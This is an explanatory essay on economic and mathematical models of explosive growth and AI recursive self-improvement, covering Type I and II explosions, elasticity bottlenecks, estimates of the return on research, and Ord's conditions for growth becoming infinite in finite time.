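Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what Roodman's model predicted when he fitted it only to data from before each date. Since 1990 output has been lower than the model predicted. A sudden rise in the growth rate followed by a steadier period would produce this pattern of errors, which supports Hanson's account of the industrial revolution. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman accepted that acceleration may come in episodes.

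Garfinkel argued that a single transition around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated an exponent like Roodman's B at between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that three exponentials poorly fit the data after 1500, the only period with reasonably good data. Garfinkel answered that a transition between modes could be messy, especially after maize and potatoes from the Americas raised food production in the Old World.

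Better figures for the population around AD 1 would help distinguish a hyperbola from a single farming mode. A hyperbola requires faster growth between then and 1500 than in the previous ten thousand years, while a single farming mode requires roughly the same rate in both periods. Christiano thought the usual estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, enough to hide the difference. Regional records may help more than world totals, because many local steps could add up to a smooth world curve. Archaeologists have used radiocarbon dates to trace population, and some of these records show surges in different regions at different times.

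Recent growth is easier to measure. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew by a factor of about 2.3 if new goods are counted as DeLong did. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent, reaching infinity in 2047, implies a factor of about 2.5. Hanson's plain sum implies 2.4, and his preferred version 2.7. The plain sum comes closest because its growth holds steady instead of speeding up.

The next doubling will be a clearer test. Measured from the 2019 level, it would come in about 2028 on the smooth curve, about 2031 on Hanson's preferred version, 2034 in a steady mode that doubles every 15 years, and 2038 at the pace of 2000 to 2019. Under Roodman's exponent, each doubling should also raise the growth rate by nearly half. If the rate stays flat through another whole doubling, that would be strong evidence against continuous acceleration, but it would not show that a new mode is coming.

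On Hanson's account, a new growth mode might first appear in one part of the economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took around a century to double at that time, but later reached a similar rate. The equivalent today would be a sector that doubles every few weeks or months and keeps up that pace as it becomes a large part of the economy. Most fast-growing sectors slow down well before they get that large.

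A sudden acceleration in world output would at first fit both Hanson's account, in which a new growth mode settles at a constant doubling time, and the hyperbolic account, in which doubling times keep shrinking. Economists would need to see several doublings at the new speed to tell which was happening. If Hanson's estimate of a two-week doubling time is right, they could tell within a few months.

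## Economists' two kinds of growth explosion

The curves that Hanson and Roodman fitted describe how output has grown. Other economists have started from the opposite end and worked out what machines would have to do for growth to keep accelerating. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguished two possible results:

- In a *Type I* explosion, growth rates rise without limit, but output is finite at every date.
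- In a *Type II* explosion, output becomes infinite on a finite date.

Double exponential growth is Type I and hyperbolic growth is Type II. The paper classifies Kurzweil's singularity as Type I, which matches his equations. It classifies Vinge's as Type II, although Vinge had told his critics in 1998 that he did not expect anything to become infinite.

### What machines would have to do

In an ordinary economy, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could do every task in producing goods and services, this limit would disappear. Output would be

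Y = AK

where K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and A is the level of technology. Suppose people invest a fraction s of output, a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, and technology improves at the rate g. Output then grows at the rate

g + sA − δ

Because A appears in the growth rate itself, steady technological progress makes growth accelerate, producing a Type I explosion. For example, suppose technology improves by 2% a year, a fifth of output is invested and 5% of capital wears out each year. If A starts at 0.3, output grows by 3% a year at first. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 9%. Growth reaches 21% after 70 years and 45% after 105 years.

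A Type II explosion can occur if machines take over research, even if people still produce the goods. Technology then improves according to

dA/dt = K × A^φ

The number φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. If φ is above zero, the level of technology, A, becomes infinite in a finite time. Better technology raises output, part of the output pays for more machines, and the machines improve technology further. The paper explains the mathematics with a simpler version that replaces the stock of machines, K, with A, giving dA/dt = A^(1+φ). Growth in this version is hyperbolic when φ is 1 and exponential when φ is 0. If φ is negative because the easy discoveries have already been made, growth slows down.

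Type II growth can be much slower than Type I growth for a long time. If A grows by 2% a year at first, the simpler version of Type II reaches infinity after 50/φ years. When φ is 0.1, that takes 500 years. After a century, growth is still only about 2.5% a year, while the Type I economy in the example is growing by more than 40% a year.

### How one remaining human task can prevent both

Suppose a garden shed takes one person a day to design and another day to build, so ten people can make five sheds a day. If software does all the design, all ten people can build, and they make ten sheds a day. Better software cannot raise output further.

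In this example, design cannot replace building at all. Most firms can substitute one input for another to some extent; for example, a more careful design might save building time. The *elasticity of substitution* is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If design becomes 1% cheaper relative to building, and firms then use 0.5% more design for each hour of building, the elasticity is 0.5.

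The table shows output as machine input M rises and human input stays at 1. It equals 2/(1/M + 1) when the elasticity is 0.5, √M when it is 1, and ((√M + 1)/2)² when it is 2.

| Machine input | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

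If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output, here to 2. If it is 1 or more, output has no ceiling. The elasticity also affects how income is divided. When machine input reaches 100 in a competitive market, the share of income going to machines is about 1% if the elasticity is 0.5 and 91% if it is 2. The share is small in the first case because machines become cheap when they are abundant but still need a scarce input.

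Aghion and his co-authors regard an elasticity below 1 as the natural case. If it were higher, machines could substitute for researchers so easily that piling up capital would produce a Type II explosion even without further automation. Below 1, a Type I explosion requires machines to do every task in producing goods, and a Type II explosion requires them to do every task in research. Automating nearly every task is not enough. In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100%, but growth settles at 2% a year.

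If the elasticity is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and b their share of research tasks. In a slightly simplified form, the equations are

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

dA/dt = K^b × A^φ

where L is labour, and a Type II explosion occurs if b is greater than (1 − a)(1 − φ). When φ is 0.5, machines need to do just over a third of the tasks in both areas. When φ is −2, so that discoveries become much harder to find, the threshold rises to three-quarters. A step in the proof that Aghion and colleagues published was wrong, but the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof, so the result stands.

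The scarce input could be energy rather than labour. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits their efficiency. If production needs both computing and energy, energy would still limit output even if a superintelligence could think infinitely fast. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this may be why faster computers have not sped up growth, a fact Hanson noted in 1998.

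### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) applies similar reasoning to American data. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, defined the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, a fast but finite rate. He considered two ways the economy could reach it.

On the demand side, consumers might spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, such as digital services. If they substitute readily enough, these goods come to dominate spending, and total consumption grows about as fast as consumption of these goods. That could be very fast, but growth would settle at that rate instead of accelerating forever. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that the categories with the fastest-falling prices instead took a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by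 about 0.1% a year.

On the supply side, firms might replace labour with computers and software, which Nordhaus called information capital. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100% and growth accelerates without limit, as in a Type I explosion. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose productivity improves by 10% a year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rose ever faster, because total income grew faster than workers' share of it shrank.

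He then proposed six tests of whether the supply-side route was under way.

| Test | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital is above 1 | About 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
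| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mostly because of intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden progress in computing shows up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Both positive results suggest that a growth explosion is far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. If that share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would pass 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. By the information capital test, the explosion would be more than a century away.

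These dates come from extending slow trends, but growth in Nordhaus's simulation looks ordinary for decades before it rises sharply. His data also end by 2015, so he measured the elasticity for machines that could do much less of people's work than present AI systems can. The tests are good evidence that no explosion had begun by then, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if machines could suddenly do most jobs.

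### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with a new introduction about the AI boom. He argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1%.

He calls this a knife-edge because small differences in elasticity determine whether the industry shrinks to almost nothing or dominates the economy. If the price of computation halves ten times and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 32 times as much, but total spending falls to a thirty-second of its old level. With an elasticity of 1, spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rises 32-fold, so an industry that began at 3% of the economy would take in almost as much as the whole economy once produced.

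Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has remained roughly constant. Later figures suggest the elasticity may be a little lower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of American private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite the vast increase in computing power.

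Quiggin's 2005 review gives an everyday example of uneven progress. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. In 2026 he described two possible futures: superintelligent agents might make AI grow until it takes over the economy, or AI might transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. The second would still bring large benefits, but most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost. In November he found the second "a bit more plausible", though he thought nobody could tell for sure.

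The past elasticity is an unreliable guide because it describes computers that mostly needed a person to use them. Demand could become much more elastic if computation began to replace the person. But elastic demand alone would not make the curve vertical, because in Nordhaus's demand-side route an industry can come to account for most spending without growth accelerating forever.

### Arguments for and against explosive growth

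In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the wider debate. They defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, enough to double it in about two years and eight months. They gave three arguments for it, all of which assume AI that can widely replace human workers.

The first is that an economy run by machines would have increasing returns. If everything that production needs can be built, doubling all of it should double output. Doubling research as well would improve technology. Estimates for the United States suggest that although ideas are getting harder to find, doubling research effort still eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. Doubling all inputs would then multiply output by 2.5, which is enough for hyperbolic growth. The loop fails if some inputs, such as land,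 are so scarce that doubling the rest raises output by less than about 60%.

The second argument needs only cheap digital workers, not better technology. A machine equivalent to one worker is estimated to cost about $15,000, based on the price of computer chips and an estimate of how much computing a brain does. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at the same chip prices. But chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The $15,000 estimate does not include the cost of robots.

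Under the third argument, people still do some tasks, and output makes a single large rise. If people are still needed for a fraction f of tasks, they all move to those tasks while machines do the rest at almost no cost. Output then rises by a factor of 1/f², assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If a tenth of tasks remain, output rises a hundredfold. At 30% growth a year, that would take about seventeen and a half years, after which growth could return to normal. Spread over 80 years, the same gain would mean growth of only 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because it assumes unlimited machine input. If AI supplied only nine times as much input to each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold.

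They also considered nine objections. They judged five of them "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI systems that people cannot trust to do what they want, and failures in economic statistics. They judged the other four "very unlikely" to do so: that research may be too hard, that people may prefer human services, that earlier inventions did not speed up growth, and that physics sets limits.

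They concluded that if AI able to do nearly all human work arrives this century, explosive growth is about as likely as not. These ratings are judgements, and the conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Economists who emphasise bottlenecks mostly doubt that machines will soon be able to do nearly everything.

### Weak links in the data

Charles Jones, one of the authors of the 2017 paper, has since tried to measure how much bottlenecks matter. He and Christopher Tonetti call them weak links, because the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. They assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

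(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so making it free would raise GDP by less than 1%. Making all cognitive work free, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth.

The second figure depends heavily on the elasticity. Output rises by half if the elasticity is 0.5 and more than triples if it is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti cite an average estimate of 0.3 for capital and labour, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, and Nordhaus could not distinguish it from 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for individual tasks, because firms can also respond to costs by automating more tasks. Their calculation keeps the work done on all other tasks fixed. If the resources freed from cognitive work could move to those tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, output would rise by nearly 80% even with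 an elasticity of 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In one version, machines keep improving as they have across American private business since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, growth is almost the same whether or not machines will eventually be able to do every task. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth climbs slowly towards a steady 19% a year.

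In the other version, all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This is a Type II explosion, though the weak links still delay it for decades.

The estimates behind these dates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how much of each task machines had done in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". They calculated from its answers that machines across private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The results have also changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

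### Automating the bottlenecks

The usual reply is that a task is a bottleneck only until machines can do it too. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the last tasks automated would then bring the largest gains. In their formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks raises output fourfold. Going from 50% to 90% raises it another 25-fold, and going from 90% to 99% another hundredfold. Steady progress in automation would therefore produce disappointing growth for a long time, followed by very rapid growth. Both sides expect slow growth early on, so observing it cannot settle the argument.

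Jones accepts much of this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that faster growth requires "the vast majority of the weak links to be automated away", and he sees the dispute as being about how long that takes. He and Tonetti expect humans to keep doing some tasks for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

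*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, expects it to happen sooner. Replying to a version of the model whose fastest scenario had growth of 13% in 2040, the post predicts at least 30%. It objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. The model allows new ways of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox, but it does not let anyone drop the task. Real technologies sometimes make a task unnecessary, as email did with carrying letters. If AI finds many ways to skip tasks, the historical elasticity is too low to be a good guide.

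Growth also depends on which bottlenecks are removed first. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Growth might therefore stay fairly ordinary if an AI system did all the work of scientists but could not build or run a factory.

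The reply works best for bottlenecks in human labour. Machines can in principle learn to wire a house, but learning cannot create land or change the laws of thermodynamics. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold. If output needed land in fixed proportion, 30% annual growth would exhaust a hundredfold expansion in about seventeen and a half years.

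## AI that improves AI, and when its growth could become vertical

Shortages of land, power plants and electricians can hold back a whole economy, but a laboratory that writes software depends on them much less. Several researchers have therefore modelled a narrower loop, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. These models express Good's intelligence explosion as equations. A very small change in the assumptions can determine whether a model reaches infinity on a finite date or never does.

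### Solomonoff's artificial computer scientists

In Chalmers's speed explosion, computer speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months and so on, until it becomes infinite in year 4. This is a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, and Ord uses the same version.

Solomonoff's original version, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more gradual and includes human researchers and a budget. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years.

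Let c be the size of the whole community, starting at 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. R is the amount spent each year on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

In the first equation, money buys researchers, and it buys more of them as computers get cheaper. In the second, more researchers make computers cheaper faster. Together they give

dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

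The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity in finite time however small the budget is. If the yearly budget could buy a second community as large as the human one at the starting price (R = 1), c would reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21.

Solomonoff based his forecast on the middle budget. He estimated that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 on would make the community's size infinite around 2036. The community would take more than five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold, and it would reach a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before becoming infinite.

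He took the infinity to mean that the equations had broken down, and he expected growth of at least a hundredfold instead. He compared the effect to people receiving relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers in a single year. His forecast assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, which had required a series of new technologies. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

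### Moravec's search for the threshold

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec (1999) examined how strong the feedback between computer speed and the world's knowledge must be for growth to become vertical. He first assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite on a finite date. If people and computers both contribute, growth resembles Moore's law for a long time, but speed still eventually becomes infinite.

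Moravec soon decided that the first assumption was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge (V = W), knowledge grows exponentially. If both the power of each computer and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge (V = W²), and knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. He was surprised to find the threshold between two such modest assumptions.

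Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked at the threshold more closely with the rule

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n)

When x starts at 1, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. With an exponent of 2, this happens at time 1; with 1.1, at time 10; and with 1.01, at time 100. Weaker feedback delays this point, but x still becomes infinite in finite time as long as the exponent is above 1.

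Moravec had to use a logarithm instead of a power to get growth that was faster than exponential but stayed finite. The rule dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred, but raising the factor in brackets to any power above 1 makes x infinite in a finite time again. He could include further factors containing the logarithm of a logarithm, and so on, each of which made growth faster but still finite.

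Whether a model reaches infinity can therefore depend on a choice of formula that past data neither support nor contradict. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives an example in which the machines' level, A, starts at a hundredth of the human level. While people design the machines, A doubles every 18 months, so it reaches the human level after ten years. Machines then take over the design work, and only from this point does the choice of formula affect the result. A reaches infinity about two years and two months later if its growth is proportional to A², but never does if its growth is proportional to A log A.

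### Research labour and harder ideas

Most recent models use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the capability of AI and k is a constant. Growth is linear when r is 0 and exponential when r is 1. When r is above 1, A becomes infinite on a finite date.

The value of r depends on two effects that economists have studied in ordinary research. One is duplication. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. The other is that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. An equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 includes both:

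dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The number λ is at most 1 and falls as duplication gets worse, while β is above zero and rises as ideas become harder to find. If L stays constant, A grows more slowly than exponentially, because its exponent, 1 − β, is below 1.

AI changes this by supplying the labour. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat A as the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people. As Ord explains, research labour is then the available computing power C multiplied by A, since twice the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives

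dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, r is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is larger than β, so that the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next one. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.25 and A reaches infinity. With the values swapped, r is 0.75 and A eventually falls behind any exponential.

Solomonoff expected duplication to be less of a problem for machines. He added in an afterthought that doubling the size of a machine should more than double its scientific output, because its parts can share everything they know, while scientists have to share knowledge mostly by talking. That would put λ above 1.

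Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as roughly a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Estimates of the return on research

Whether r is above 1 is partly an empirical question. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered AI systems that can do all AI research with a fixed stock of computers, so that only software improves.

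They illustrate the loop with a single artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, and the same computers can run two researchers. If each doubling needs 50% more papers than the one before, the next needs three papers and takes a month and a half. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. If each needs three times as many papers as the one before, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. The boundary between speeding up and slowing down is where each needs twice as many papers. Every doubling then takes two months, and growth is steadily exponential.

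Eth and Davidson also use the letter r, but for the return on research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Like the exponent, it has a threshold of 1, above which progress accelerates. The research group Epoch AI estimated the return at 1.4 for image recognition, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of published authors as a measure of research. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

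These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better training after a model's main training run and entirely new capabilities. Allowing for them, Eth and Davidson put the return at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the past data came from a period of rapid growth in computing power, and much of the progress may be due to the larger experiments this allowed. But better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and researchers can learn a lot about large systems from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

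Davidson and Houlden (2025) later estimated the value at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) cite this estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* as evidence that software progress is about as likely as not to get faster and faster.

The table shows how much the return matters, assuming that the first doubling takes one month and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. A return of R then corresponds to an exponent r of 2 − 1/R.

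| Return on research | Exponent r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times | never |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times | never |
| 1 | 1 | the same | never |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 times | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.4 months |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 times | 2.5 months |

Davidson and Houlden's range therefore includes both a process that reaches infinity within one season and one with only three doublings in its first year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports similarly wide estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, with each range extending from below 1 to above it. It also objects that the available measures of research and progress are very imperfect. A count of authors, for example, ignores how good the researchers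 are and how many of them publish nothing.

A return below 1 would not necessarily mean slow progress. With a return of 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress from all sources. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene. Even if one occurred, they expect the return would fall below 1 as software approached its physical limits.

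If improvements in software alone cannot sustain acceleration, adding improvements in hardware may be enough. Each doubling of research on computer chips has historically doubled computing power per dollar about five times. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that AI-driven chip design would accelerate by itself at about 65%, and the chance for software, chip design and chip factories together at about 90%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

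### The blow-up condition

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, anything faster than an exponential reaches infinity. Ord argues that this is a consequence of the formula and not of self-improvement, and he starts from a more general rule:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f can be any function, as long as it stays above zero so that progress never stalls. A small gain dA takes dA/f(A) units of time, so Ord's test of adding up the time for every gain becomes

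t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. When f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1. When f(A) is A log(A), the time A needs to reach a given level rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of that level. Starting from 2.718, A takes 5.4 units of time to reach 10^100 and only 7.7 to reach 10^1000, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

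Ord describes one way this could happen. Suppose there are A artificial researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows because they learn from one another. If each one's contribution is proportional to log(A), total progress is proportional to A log(A). But duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth below this narrow zone, and slightly stronger feedback would push it above.

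A can also grow at very different rates before it reaches infinity, depending on f(A). If f(A) is e^A and time is measured in years, A becomes infinite on a finite date, but half a minute earlier it is still only about 14. If f(A) is A(log A)², growth eventually outpaces any hyperbola but is spread more evenly over the time before the asymptote.

### Why each turn of the loop has to get shorter

An AI system must be built before it can help design its successor. A differential equation leaves out this delay by treating every tiny improvement as if it immediately sped up the search for the next. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

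The first nuclear reactor shows why the length of a cycle matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the same multiplication had come from the immediate neutrons alone, the growth would still have been exponential, but the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

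Ord calls the length of one turn of the loop the *generation time*. If it is constant, A can't reach infinity on a finite date, however large the improvements become, just as Bellina and colleagues argued for populations that change in steps. Suppose A starts at 1, and each turn takes a month and adds A² to A. A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and after six months it is about 10 trillion. This growth is double exponential, whereas the corresponding differential equation would have reached infinity after one month.

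For growth in separate steps to reach infinity in a finite time, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time. Generations of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on would fit, because they add up to one year, but generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit.

Ord combines this with a requirement on the improvements. Let Tₙ be the time the nth turn takes and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. His theorem is that A becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

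- The sum of all the Tₙ is finite. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradox.
- The sum of all the ΔAₙ grows without limit.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns finish before any given date. If the second fails, A never passes some finite level, even after infinitely many turns. If both hold, infinitely many turns finish by a finite date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

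Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the turns take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each one multiplies A by 2^A, then A grows enormously but is still finite in every year. If instead the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the times add up to about 100.6 years and A is infinite by then, even though the first million turns raise it by only about 14.

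A shrinking doubling time is not enough to make growth vertical either. If improvements get larger but each turn still takes a month, A's doubling time falls towards zero while A stays finite. Ord concludes that growth that is faster than exponential but always finite is the default once the steps are taken into account, whereas it was a curiosity in the differential equations.

### Solomonoff's loop with a one-month minimum

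Solomonoff's loop, in Ord's version, meets both conditions because each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and computer speed becomes infinite in month 48. A minimum doubling time would prevent this. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new machines. The first five doublings still finish in month 46.5, but the sixth takes a month instead of three weeks, and every later one also takes a month. Speed then keeps doubling but never becomes infinite. Computers are 64 times faster than at the start in month 48, and about a quadrillion times faster when the fiftieth doubling finishes in month 91.5.

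Training runs could become much shorter before reaching such a minimum. Eth and Davidson point out that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to finish training sooner. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the previous one, infinitely many runs would fit into 20 months. But gains used to shorten runs can't also make the systems more capable, so the return on research has to be high enough for both.

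Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can already rewrite the software tools around a model within seconds, but these improvements soon run out unless the model itself changes. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He expects AI to shorten all of these improvement loops by a large factor until each reaches a minimum. No experiment has established how long these minimums are, but their existence is hard to dispute. Eth and Davidson note that signals take time to travel through a computer, so even the fastest software can't improve itself instantly.

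A minimum does not by itself determine what kind of growth follows. If each turn adds a fixed amount, A eventually rises in a straight line. If each turn multiplies A by a fixed factor, which Ord finds plausible, growth settles into a new exponential. He expects an intelligence explosion of this second kind to go through four phases:

0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
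1. AI systems take over more and more of the work, and the generation time falls. Growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until the curve is flat.

Up to phase 2, this resembles Hanson's change from one growth mode to a faster one. A hyperbola could fit phase 1 well but predict an infinity that the later phases never reach.

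### When the vertical line comes from the measure

A graph can also have a vertical asymptote when nothing extraordinary is happening. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time it runs between failures. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks, and this share falls by one percentage point each month. The average number of tasks it completes per mistake starts at ten, then rises to 20 after five months, 100 after nine months, and infinity after ten. The graph of tasks per mistake is a hyperbola, even though the error rate falls to zero in a straight line.

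Ord compares this to a difficulty in the theory of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained infinities at the edge and at the centre of a black hole. Physicists needed decades to establish that the infinity at the edge came from the coordinates he had used. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed the coordinates.

One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is the *time horizon*, which the evaluation group METR uses to measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a person would need for them. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long the task. But it could still learn from experience less well than people, need far more examples or lack creativity, because the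 test doesn't measure these things. Other systems could also do the same work with much less computing, or solve harder problems.

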